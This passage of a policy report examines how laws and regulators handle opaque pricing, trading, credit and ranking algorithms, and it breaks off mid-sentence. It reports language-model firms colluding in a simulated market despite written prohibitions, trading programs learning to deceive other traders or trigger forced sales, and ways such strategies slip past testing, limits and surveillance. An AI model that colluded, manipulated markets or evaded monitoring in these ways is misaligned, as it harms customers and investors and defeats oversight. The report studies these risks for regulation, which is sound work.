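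Legislators dropped that wording. According to *California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025), from Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's office, later amendments answered business objections and helped win the attorney general's support. Companies using their own pricing tools "remain unaffected", according to an official analysis quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. The law therefore doesn't cover the booksellers if they use different programs. If they rent the same one, it probably meets the definition, but they still haven't conspired with or coerced anyone.

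New York adopted a stronger rule for rented homes. Its law treats a landlord as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents using recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". On September 29, 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing that provision, in a case brought by RealPage.

Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the judge thought the rule would cover even a landlord who hired a consultant to analyze public rents with software. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) reports that the judge treated price recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution partly protects, and called the decision a "close call".

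The injunction does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and a separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains in force. On October 14, the attorney general asked the judge to reconsider. RealPage opposed the request later that month (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

New Jersey's law, which takes effect in July 2027, may be easier to defend because it concerns competitors' private information and parallel pricing. It treats information as private if it is not available for free, even after a vendor mixes it with public data. If other states follow this approach to avoid New York's problem, their laws will also fail to cover independent programs that read public prices. The speech argument might be weaker for a program that sets its owner's prices directly, because such a program makes no recommendations, but RealPage's case concerned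 recommendations.

### Harrington's ban on collusive strategies

Harrington would ban certain pricing algorithms, whether or not their owners had agreed on anything or knew what the programs had learned. The ban would cover strategies that support high prices by rewarding a rival for keeping its price up and punishing it for cutting its price.

His two-price game shows how this could work. If the law forbade a program to respond to its rival's last price, only four of the sixteen possible strategies would remain: always charge the high price, always charge the low price, repeat its own last price, or switch from its own last price. A rival cannot influence any of these, so it always earns more by charging the low price. If both sellers noticed this, high prices would not last.

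Harrington does not recommend such a simple ban for real markets, where sellers have good reasons to watch their rivals. He proposes a research program to find properties that are common in collusive algorithms and rare in competitive ones. One measure of a proposed ban is:

likelihood ratio = share of collusive algorithms it catches ÷ share of competitive algorithms it catches

A ban that caught 80% of collusive algorithms and 5% of competitive ones would catch collusive algorithms at 16 times the rate of competitive ones. The petrol screen described earlier had the same ratio, yet most of the towns it flagged had no collusion, because collusion was rare.

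How an examiner would test a program depends on its design. Some programs first estimate demand and then use a separate set of instructions to choose a price. An examiner can read those instructions to see whether they take rivals' future reactions into account. Neural networks are too complicated for this, so the examiner would have to run them in different situations and record the prices they set.

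To test a hotel's program, the examiner could choose a quiet Tuesday, a busy Saturday and the night of the town's festival. For each night, the examiner would enter a competitor's price of $200 and then $180, keep everything else the same, and compare the prices the program sets for the hotel. The program may have changed since the period under investigation, but Harrington thinks its reaction to rivals could stay fairly stable even while other details change.

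Companies could run the same test regularly and prevent their programs from learning a forbidden strategy. The companies would then know in advance what the law prohibits, which partly addresses the worry about punishing a shopkeeper for something nobody could have predicted.

### Would the ban stop useful pricing tools?

One objection is that the ban would also cover software that helps customers. Software that lowers a hotel's price when a competitor lowers its own is helping the hotel compete, but a company that fears prosecution might switch this feature off. Data limits have a similar drawback. The American Antitrust Institute cites evidence that rents fall faster in weak markets where many landlords use pricing software, and points out that a model trained on old, statewide data may be slower to respond when local demand drops.

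Harrington replies that the useful parts of pricing software are largely separate from the harmful ones. Software helps a seller estimate demand, find the best price for current conditions, change it quickly and adjust it to individual customers. None of this requires influencing what rivals will charge later. Random price experiments and personal discounts make collusion harder, because the experiments disrupt coordination and rivals have trouble seeing the discounts. He calls this a first assessment.

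The reply works better for deliberate planning than for simple reactions. In Tran and Yu's market, a seller interested only in current profit would still match part of a rival's price cut, but matching the whole cut kept prices high. A law would therefore have to limit how strongly a program may react, and the right limit depends on demand and costs in each market. A single limit for all markets would be easier to apply, but it would allow some punishment of price cuts and forbid some honest competition.

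Still, this approach could cover the two booksellers, because it depends on what their programs do and doesn't require an agreement between the owners. It would probably miss Courthoud's programs, which would charge the same price whether the examiner entered $200 or $180 as the rival's price.

Lawmakers could extend the ban to programs that respond to their own price cuts by cutting further. But a shop clearing winter coats also does this when it marks them down to $80 and then to $60. An examiner would have to keep the stock and the season the same to tell self-punishment from a clearance sale. Permitting only low-regret programs would address self-punishment without a special rule, though the audit would need far more data.

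### Automatic fines in a simulated market

A rule can also leave programs free to learn any strategy but make the harmful ones unprofitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with two firms, each run by a language model. The firms chose how much of two goods to make, and the market set the prices, which fell as total output rose.

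The market follows an earlier experiment by Lin and co-authors, in which the price of each good was 100 minus half its total output. In one version, one firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The table shows the outcomes calculated from these numbers for three ways of sharing the market.

| What each firm makes | Price of each good | Profit per firm |
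|---|---|---|
| About 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other (competitive) | 63 | 1,444 |
| 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other | 70 | 1,800 |
| 30 units of each good | 70 | 1,500 |

The firms can therefore gain by dividing the goods between them, as the language models in the earlier experiment had learned to do without communicating. In the new experiment, one group of firms had no rules, a second received written instructions that prohibited collusion, and a third faced public rules that a separate program enforced.

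That program checked firms' output without using the models' reasoning. It looked for firms that changed their output together, firms whose output stayed unusually similar, goods that came mostly from one firm, and firms that concentrated on one good. It could issue a warning, then take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspend a firm from the market. Firms could earn relief by returning to more competitive output. Every round, they received a notice of their status and how to improve it.

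The condition for deterring a firm that cares only about profit is:

chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from colluding

In the example above, dividing the goods earns each firm an extra 356 a round. If the program catches this half the time, the sanction has to cost at least 712.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each set of rules and scored every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

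| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition only | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Public rules with sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written prohibition barely helped, and GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when it was paired with itself. Adding a prohibition to an agent's instructions will therefore probably do little to help a company comply with the law.

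The rules alone did not make the firms comply. Over 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It acted against at least one firm in 81 of those runs.

The scores probably make the sanctions look more effective than they were. They measure how concentrated the production of each good is and how much each firm specializes, which are the same two things the program punished firms for. Suppose both firms responded by making 30 units of each good, as in the last row of the first table. Customers would still pay 70, but the score would be 0, even though the program might detect that the firms' output was too similar. Total profit was 16% lower with sanctions than with no rules, but that figure includes the fines, so it does not show that customers paid less.

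Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to stay just within fixed limits, and that a market with two firms leaves out much of what happens in real markets. The limits also depend on costs. If each firm's more expensive good cost 70 to make instead of 50, competing firms would each make only their cheaper good. A program that kept the old limits would fine them for doing so. To use such a system, a marketplace would first have to find out its sellers' costs.

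## How financial regulators handle trading systems they cannot read

Brokers and stock exchanges have enforced automatic limits on trading programs for years. They block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and they can cut off a program within seconds, usually without knowing its strategy. A marketplace that wanted to police pricing software could use many of the same controls. But regulators designed them mainly to prevent accidents, and a program can harm other traders even when it doesn't malfunction.

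### Earning more by trading less

Traders can collude by ordering fewer shares than they would if they were competing. Suppose a share costs $100, and two funds privately learn that it is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they order between them raises the price by $1, because heavy buying suggests good news. Each fund's profit is the number of shares it buys times the difference between $112 and the final price.

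| Fund A orders | Fund B orders | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

At 4,000 shares each, neither fund can gain by changing its order alone. If both cut their orders to 3,000, each earns 12.5% more, although either could earn still more by ordering 4,500 while the other stays at 3,000. The people who sell to the funds then get $106 a share instead of $108, and the price is further from the true value, which hurts anyone who relies on it.

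In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the funds with Q-learning programs. In their simulated market, the programs traded a new asset each period, and only they knew its value. Noise traders placed random orders, while other investors bought when the price was low and sold when it was high, without following the news. A market maker set the price after seeing the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them. Each program chose among 15 order sizes. It knew the previous period's price and value but never saw its rival's orders.

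The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session only when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. The programs learned to hold back in their trading in both calm and noisy markets, but for different reasons.

In a calm market where many investors ignored the news, the price revealed roughly how much the programs had ordered. Two programs reached an average collusion index of about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than they would have under competition. To find out what kept their orders small, the researchers added an unexpected order that moved the price against both programs. The programs did not react when this order was tiny. When it was at least 2.5% of a program's usual order, both traded aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount whatever its size, and eased off in the period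 after that.

Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, because a large enough price movement triggers the punishment. Here the programs punished each other even though neither had ordered more than usual. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

### Giving up on large orders too soon

In a noisy market, a fund can tell little from the price about what a rival did, so this kind of punishment cannot work. The programs still held back because of how they learned from bad luck. Suppose fund B always orders 3,000 shares, and noise traders are equally likely to buy or sell 6,000. The table shows fund A's profit.

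| Fund A orders | Noise traders buy | Noise traders sell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $0 | $36,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | −$6,750 | $47,250 | $20,250 |

The larger order is better on average. But a program that first tries it on a bad day loses money, lowers its estimate of the order's value and may not try it again for a long time, which leaves the error uncorrected. If it first tries the order on a good day, it overestimates the value, but it keeps placing the order and later results correct the estimate. Large orders are the most exposed to noise, so programs abandon them most often.

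Dou and colleagues call this bias over-pruning. When they forced one program to trade more in a noisy market, it earned more, and its rival earned less but did not respond. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* also attributes restraint among Q-learning traders to over-pruning.

The two causes need different remedies. Hiding past prices would stop programs from using them to trigger punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory or complexity could make over-pruning worse.

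Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement or intent. His objection is fair for over-pruning, where a program has overlooked a profitable order, but weaker for price triggers, where programs do punish aggressive trading. Either way, Dou and colleagues found that more restraint made prices less accurate and left the market less able to absorb large orders.

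Whether this happens in real markets is much less certain. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), fully autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread. Trading firms that used neural networks mostly put them inside rule-based systems with a person involved. Many markets also lack enough good data to train an autonomous trader, but Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets.

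### Learning to mislead other traders

A program can also learn to profit by deceiving others. Suppose its task is to buy 1,000 shares at around $50. During training, it sometimes places large orders to sell at slightly higher prices. Other programs predict from these orders that the price is about to fall, and lower their own offers to $49.98. The program buys its shares at that price, saving $20, and cancels the sell orders. Because the sequence was profitable, training makes the program more likely to repeat it, and the program needs no concept of deception to learn it.

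The Bank of England describes a possibility that would affect far more people, in which models learn that they earn more when markets are under stress and then act to make stress more likely. For example, a fund that has borrowed heavily may have to sell its bonds if their price falls to $95. A program could learn that if it sells at $96, the price often drops to $90 soon afterwards, letting it buy the bonds back at a profit. It would then have learned to trigger forced sales, though it may have no data on the fund or its debts.

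The Bank says more autonomous models might do this in future, but gives no example of one that has. It also warns that collusion and other manipulation could emerge without the human manager intending or noticing it. In April 2026, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank was running simulations and studying with foreign authorities how AI agents might affect trading.

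### Controls that do not depend on the strategy

The EU's detailed rules for firms that trade with algorithms are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018. Before using a program, a firm must test it away from the live market and check that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must then limit what and how much the program can trade when it is introduced. Every year, the firm must review its systems and test whether they can handle twice their recent peak message volume.

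Once the program is running, automatic checks block orders whose price or size falls outside a set range and limit how many messages the program can send. If the program repeats a strategy too many times, the system disables it until a staff member turns it back on. As a last resort, the firm needs a kill switch that can cancel all its open orders at once.

High-frequency traders must also record every order in sequence, including those they cancel. Their clocks must stay within 100 microseconds of the official time so that investigators can work out the sequence of orders from different firms.

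Finally, each firm has to search its own orders automatically for signs of manipulation. Exchanges watch all their members, and authorities can combine data from several exchanges. In 2012, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared database that tracks stock and option orders from one broker or exchange to the next.

The main US rule on limits is the market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that connect directly to an exchange or give their customers a connection. The broker's own systems must block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that appears to be a mistake, before it reaches the market. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls meet the rule.

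None of this requires anyone to predict what a program will do next. The EU does require a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work, but staff could probably meet that standard by knowing a program's goal, inputs and limits, even if nobody could say how it would respond to an unusual market.

### What went wrong at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had written new code for routing customers' orders, but a technician copied it to only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a signal that had once activated an abandoned function, and on the eighth server that signal started the function again.

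The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But years earlier, Knight had moved the part of the code that counted filled shares, and had not retested the function. So the server kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades and ended up with billions of dollars' worth of shares it did not want.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market-access rule.

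The table compares this failure with the program that learned to place misleading sell orders.

| Control | Knight's faulty server | Program that misleads other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | A test of the old function would have revealed the fault | May pass if the simulated traders do not react to its orders |
| Order and loss limits | The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it | Orders are a normal size, and the program makes money |
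| Kill switch | Could have limited the loss once staff understood the problem | Nobody has a reason to use it |
| Records | Helped investigators reconstruct the failure | Show every order and cancellation, but not the reason for them |
| Surveillance | Hardly needed, because the problem was obvious | The best chance of noticing the pattern |

Firms often test a trading program by replaying past market data to see how it would have performed. These tests may never reveal a strategy of misleading other traders, because the traders in a recording cannot react to a new order, and so a misleading order earns nothing. To find the strategy, the firm would need a simulation in which other traders respond.

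Limits have a different weakness. If a firm trains a program under them, any strategy it learns will already comply. Limits can still reduce the damage by capping how much the program trades, but they don't address the restraint that Dou and colleagues found, where programs did harm by ordering less.

Surveillance can catch misleading orders if they follow a familiar pattern, such as large sell orders that disappear just after the same trader buys. A learned strategy might spread its orders over several hours, or mislead people about a share and profit from options on it. Any one exchange would then see only part of the scheme. It would be even harder to detect two firms whose programs had separately learned to trade less aggressively, since each firm's record would show a cautious trader making good profits.

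### Manipulation without intent

Spoofing is placing orders to mislead other traders and then canceling them. A 2010 US law on futures and similar markets defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before execution. The definition requires intent because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. For example, a market maker might replace its offer hundreds of times in an hour as prices change.

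Prosecutors can prove intent quite easily when a person designed the strategy. At the trial that led to the first criminal conviction under the law, the programmer who built Michael Coscia's software testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. The records supported this. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

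Suppose instead that a program learned the same conduct after its operator told it only to make a profit. The trading record could look just like Coscia's, but no programmer could testify about decoys. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, said in 2013 guidance that reckless trading does not amount to spoofing. An operator that never examined its program would therefore have a strong defense against that charge.

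The defense weakens if the firm's staff notice that the program cancels nearly all its large orders just after trading on the other side, and they leave it running. A prosecutor can then argue that they intend what it does. A separate CFTC rule against manipulative and deceptive schemes also covers reckless conduct, so an operator that ignored obvious warnings might break it. Regulators can punish poor controls too. The SEC fined Knight for them without claiming that the firm had meant to disrupt the market.

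An operator's ignorance matters less in EU law. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. An authority can find manipulation from the effect of the orders. The firm has a defense if it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the authority accepts. Intent still matters for serious criminal cases under a separate EU directive, and authorities consider a firm's degree of responsibility when they set a fine.

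This is a clear advantage in the case of the program with the misleading sell orders. An authority could compare prices before and after the orders, show that other traders reacted to them, and require the firm to stop, without having to decide whether software can intend anything. The drawback is that a firm could break the law without knowing it, as it could under the proposed rule that sellers must pass a regret audit.

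Neither law fits programs that learn to limit their trading. Their orders are all meant to be filled, so they are not spoofing. An authority could argue that their small orders keep the price at an artificial level, which the EU rules also prohibit, but it would have to explain why a trader should have bid more. Dou and colleagues note that US antitrust law also covers trading in financial markets, but a cartel case would again need an agreement.

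### The US fight over source code

In 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which included a requirement that firms trading futures with algorithms store their source code and let officials inspect it like any other business record. Officials would not have needed a subpoena, a legal demand that a firm can challenge in court.

Firms objected that their code was among their most valuable secrets, and that a leak from a government computer could destroy its value. They also saw no reason why officials should get the code more easily than in other investigations. Supporters replied that a regulator cannot oversee automated markets if it must open a formal investigation before looking at the software.

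In 2016, the CFTC proposed a compromise that would have required its commissioners to approve each demand for a firm's code. Opponents were not satisfied, and the agency withdrew the entire proposal in June 2020. Later that year, it adopted general principles that require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and respond to disruptions caused by electronic trading. The CFTC can still subpoena code when it investigates a firm.

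Routine access to source code would have been most useful for programs like Coscia's, where a person had written the strategy down. For a learned strategy, officials would also have needed the trained model and a way to run it, because source code does not contain what a program learned.

The EU takes a less intrusive approach. Its authorities can ask a firm to describe its algorithmic strategies, limits and tests. This keeps the code private, but a firm that doesn't know its program's strategy can describe only the program's goal, inputs and controls.

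### India's rule for black boxes

India directly regulates the opacity of trading programs. In *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's securities regulator, divides the programs offered to small investors into white-box programs, whose logic users can see, understand and reproduce, and black-box programs, whose logic users do not know and cannot reproduce.

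| | White box | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange must approve the program | Yes | Yes |
| Every order carries the program's identification number | Yes | Yes |
| Provider must register as a research analyst | No | Yes |
| Provider must keep a detailed research report on the program | No | Yes |
| When the logic changes | The broker asks the exchange to approve the change | The provider registers it as a new program and writes a new report |

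The order tags let an exchange trace a problem to one program and switch off only that program. Brokers are responsible for complaints about the programs they offer. SEBI supervises black-box providers through their registration as research analysts, but does not otherwise regulate the companies that provide these programs.

SEBI first planned to apply the rules from August 2025, but delayed them after brokers and software companies asked for more time. SEBI (2025) let brokers that were ready begin on October 1, 2025, and set April 1, 2026 as the start date for all brokers.

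The definition of a black box depends on what the user knows, which is sensible for protecting small investors. But it groups together programs that pose very different problems for regulators. One provider might sell a secret rule that buys a share whenever it falls 3% in a day. Another might sell a neural network that nobody understands. Both count as black boxes, although the first provider could explain its program in a sentence.

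The research report may not close this gap. SEBI's circular requires the provider to confirm to the exchange that the report exists, but doesn't specify what the report must contain or require the exchange to read it. For the neural network, the provider could honestly describe the training data, tests and past results in detail without knowing how the program would behave in a crash.

The rule about changed logic is also hard to apply to a program that keeps learning. If the network adjusts itself every night, the provider might have to register a new program each day. If small adjustments do not count, the program could gradually become very different from the one in the report without any single change requiring registration. A provider could avoid the problem by freezing the program and registering each new version, which would also give investigators a fixed version to test. But even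 a frozen program can behave differently when the market changes.

India's hosting rule may prove more useful than the report. The National Stock Exchange of India's guidance for brokers, NSE (2025), requires providers to run their programs on the broker's server. An investigator would then know where to find the working program, though the broker would also have to keep old versions.

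## Compulsory explanations, audits and outcome targets

India requires a research report for a black-box trading program, but the report can leave out the program's strategy. Regulators of lending, hiring and online platforms make more specific demands. Some require a reason for each decision, some require an outside audit, and a few require a measured result. An operator can often meet these requirements without understanding its system, but some requirements protect the people affected better than others.

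### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A lender that uses a simple scorecard can find those reasons, such as 40 points lost for a missed payment, directly in the scorecard, but a learned model may not contain any reasons that the lender can look up this way.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises lenders, said that lenders owed rejected applicants specific reasons even if an algorithm prevented the lenders from identifying those reasons accurately. According to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a lender could not simply tell applicants that they had missed the qualifying score, and a lender that could give no specific reason broke the law by using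 the model. The circular did not explain how to find the reasons.

The EU's top court reached a similar position in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The explanation she receives must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

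The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a customer's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complicated formula is not enough, because most customers could not follow it. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the court suggested that a company could instead tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority can examine the material in closed proceedings, according to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22*.

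A phone company may rely on a score without knowing how the credit agency calculated it, while the agency argues that it only supplied a number and didn't make the decision. In an earlier ruling, described in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it. The agency that runs the model must then provide the explanation.

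These duties apply to decisions that seriously affect a particular person. The price of a secondhand book rarely does, so the two booksellers would probably not have to explain their prices to anyone.

### One honest letter, two different models

A lender can produce the kind of explanation the EU court suggested without understanding its model. It changes one entry in the application, reruns the model and reports any change that would have reversed the refusal. Suppose Maria owes $8,000 and lives on the north side of her city. The lender's model refuses her, but would have approved her if she had owed $5,000. The table shows two models that fit these facts.

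| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, north side, owes $8,000 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Same application, but with debts of $5,000 | Approves | Approves |
| Similar applicant, south side, owes $8,000 | Refuses | Approves |

Model A refuses every applicant who owes more than $6,000, while model B applies that limit only on the north side of the city. Either model would refuse Maria, who lives on the north side and owes more than the limit, and her letter would truthfully give her debts as the reason. If most of the city's Black residents live on the north side, however, model B may be unlawful. Maria couldn't discover this from her own application and letter, but a regulator could tell the models apart by comparing thousands of applications from both sides of the city.

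The lender also chooses which reason to report. Perhaps the model would have approved Maria at $8,000 if her address had been different. That reason would be as true as the one about her debts, but the lender has an obvious motive to leave it out. Even a careful and honest explanation describes only how the model treats one applicant and others very similar to her.

The duty is still useful. If Maria actually owes $3,000, she can see from the letter which mistake to correct. A lender that has to explain thousands of refusals also has a reason to choose a model it can explain. The 2022 circular strengthened that incentive by making the lender, rather than the applicant, bear the consequences when the lender doesn't understand its model.

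The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, the bureau reasoned that nobody is entitled to rely on guidance that exceeds the law, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if that reduces the burden on companies. The statute still requires lenders to give specific reasons, but they have less to fear from the bureau if those reasons are poor. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* (2026) counts nearly 70 withdrawn guidance documents and reports that the bureau has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025.

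### An effect that Twitter could measure but not explain

Some effects of an algorithm can't be seen in any single decision. If a ranking system places one politician's post a little higher in one person's feed, that person has nothing they could sensibly challenge. But across millions of feeds, the same system could help one party reach many more voters than another.

Twitter was able to look for such an effect because of a decision it had made in 2016. When it began ranking posts by machine learning, it left a random 1% of users with the old feed, which showed posts in order of time. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, later compared these users with a random group whose feeds the system ranked. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter. They measured:

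amplification = (share of the ranked group that saw a post ÷ share of the unranked group that saw it) − 1

Amplification of 0% means that ranking makes no difference to the size of the audience, and 100% means that ranking doubles it. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. The main party of the right had the higher figure in six of the seven countries studied, all except Germany.

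The researchers could not establish why. The system had learned to predict which posts people would respond to, and it had no instruction to favor a party. Perhaps conservative politicians wrote posts that drew more replies, or their followers behaved differently. When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no association between party and amplification. The old feed was also not a perfectly neutral benchmark, because its users still saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared.

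Even so, this is much better evidence than an explanation of the ranking formula would have been. Twitter measured its system's effect on political speech without first learning how the system produced it. Outsiders could not have run this comparison, because only Twitter could decide which users would keep the old feed.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to make large platforms look for such effects. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess whether their design and algorithms create serious risks, including to elections, public health and children, and reduce any they find. They must also pay an outside firm to audit their compliance.

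To keep auditors independent, the act bars them from selling the platform other audit-related services in the 12 months before or after the audit. They cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and their fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor judges each duty separately, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so.

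An auditor can easily check whether a platform wrote a risk assessment and whether the responsible staff reviewed it, but judging whether the assessment found the right risks is much harder. If Twitter had never kept its 1% group, it could have written a thorough assessment of the platform's effect on elections and still missed the difference between the parties. The first audits, which platforms published in late 2024, found that several companies had failed to meet particular duties. But some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which left some of the most disputed questions open.

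The Commission enforces these rules itself and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine, €120 million, against X (formerly Twitter) for a misleading blue checkmark, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The Commission could establish all three without knowing what X's ranking system had learned. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, citing features such as endless scrolling, automatic play and personalized recommendations. It argued that TikTok had not properly assessed their effect on users.

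Looking inside the systems takes more people. In 2025 the Commission had roughly 120 staff working on the act and planned to have about 200, for some two dozen platforms and search engines. The 120 staff amount to about five for each service, while the companies employ thousands of engineers. The Commission's staff also have to read risk assessments, run investigations and defend decisions in court.

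Outside researchers can add to this capacity. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from a platform to study these risks. They may be able to obtain results from experiments the platform has already run. But a right to existing data does not require a platform to keep a control group, and without one, researchers may not be able to tell what the ranking changed, even with complete records.

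### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires a much narrower audit. Under its Local Law 144, employers may not use certain automated tools to choose among job candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, writes Mayuga, the head of the city agency responsible, in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* (2025). The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

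The auditor calculates how often candidates of each sex and race pass:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 30 of 60 men and 24 of 60 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the ratio for women is 0.80. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

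No one needs to understand the tool to do any of this, but the auditor has to measure the right thing. For tools that score candidates, the law uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The table gives an example with 100 men and 100 women, in which the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median (what the audit reports) | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
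| Get an interview | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |

The audit is correct, and the employer still interviews nine men for every woman.

Missing data can also conceal a disparity. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84, and rejects another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.56. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found that most published audits reported no ratio below 0.80, but that many tools could fall below 0.80 once the missing applicants were counted.

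A search lasting more than a year found 116 audits, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers posted a new audit over the old one at the same web address, which erased the record of how the tool had changed.

Wright and colleagues had earlier found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. They call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences hiring enough to fall under the law. An employer that decides its tool is exempt publishes nothing, just like one that is ignoring the law. The good ratios in the published audits may therefore come partly from selection, since an employer with a bad result has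 an incentive to conclude that the law does not apply to it.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025. His staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% went to the wrong place. According to a software vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17. The agency had received only two complaints in two years.

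The small number of complaints is not reassuring, because a rejected candidate may never learn that software screened her application. *New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent Hiring Process* (2025), the Comptroller's summary, notes that the agency had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing. A law that depends on disclosure is therefore least effective against companies that disclose little. The city could instead require every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses, including those it considers exempt, and then check a sample.

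### How Facebook's housing ads became skewed

Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department went further, because it required the company to change a result. A landlord can ask Facebook to show an ad to everyone in a city, but Meta's software decides which of those people see it. The department alleged that this software skewed the audience for housing ads by race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing.

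Nobody has to intend such a skew. Each time a user opens Facebook, the ads that could appear compete in an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule:

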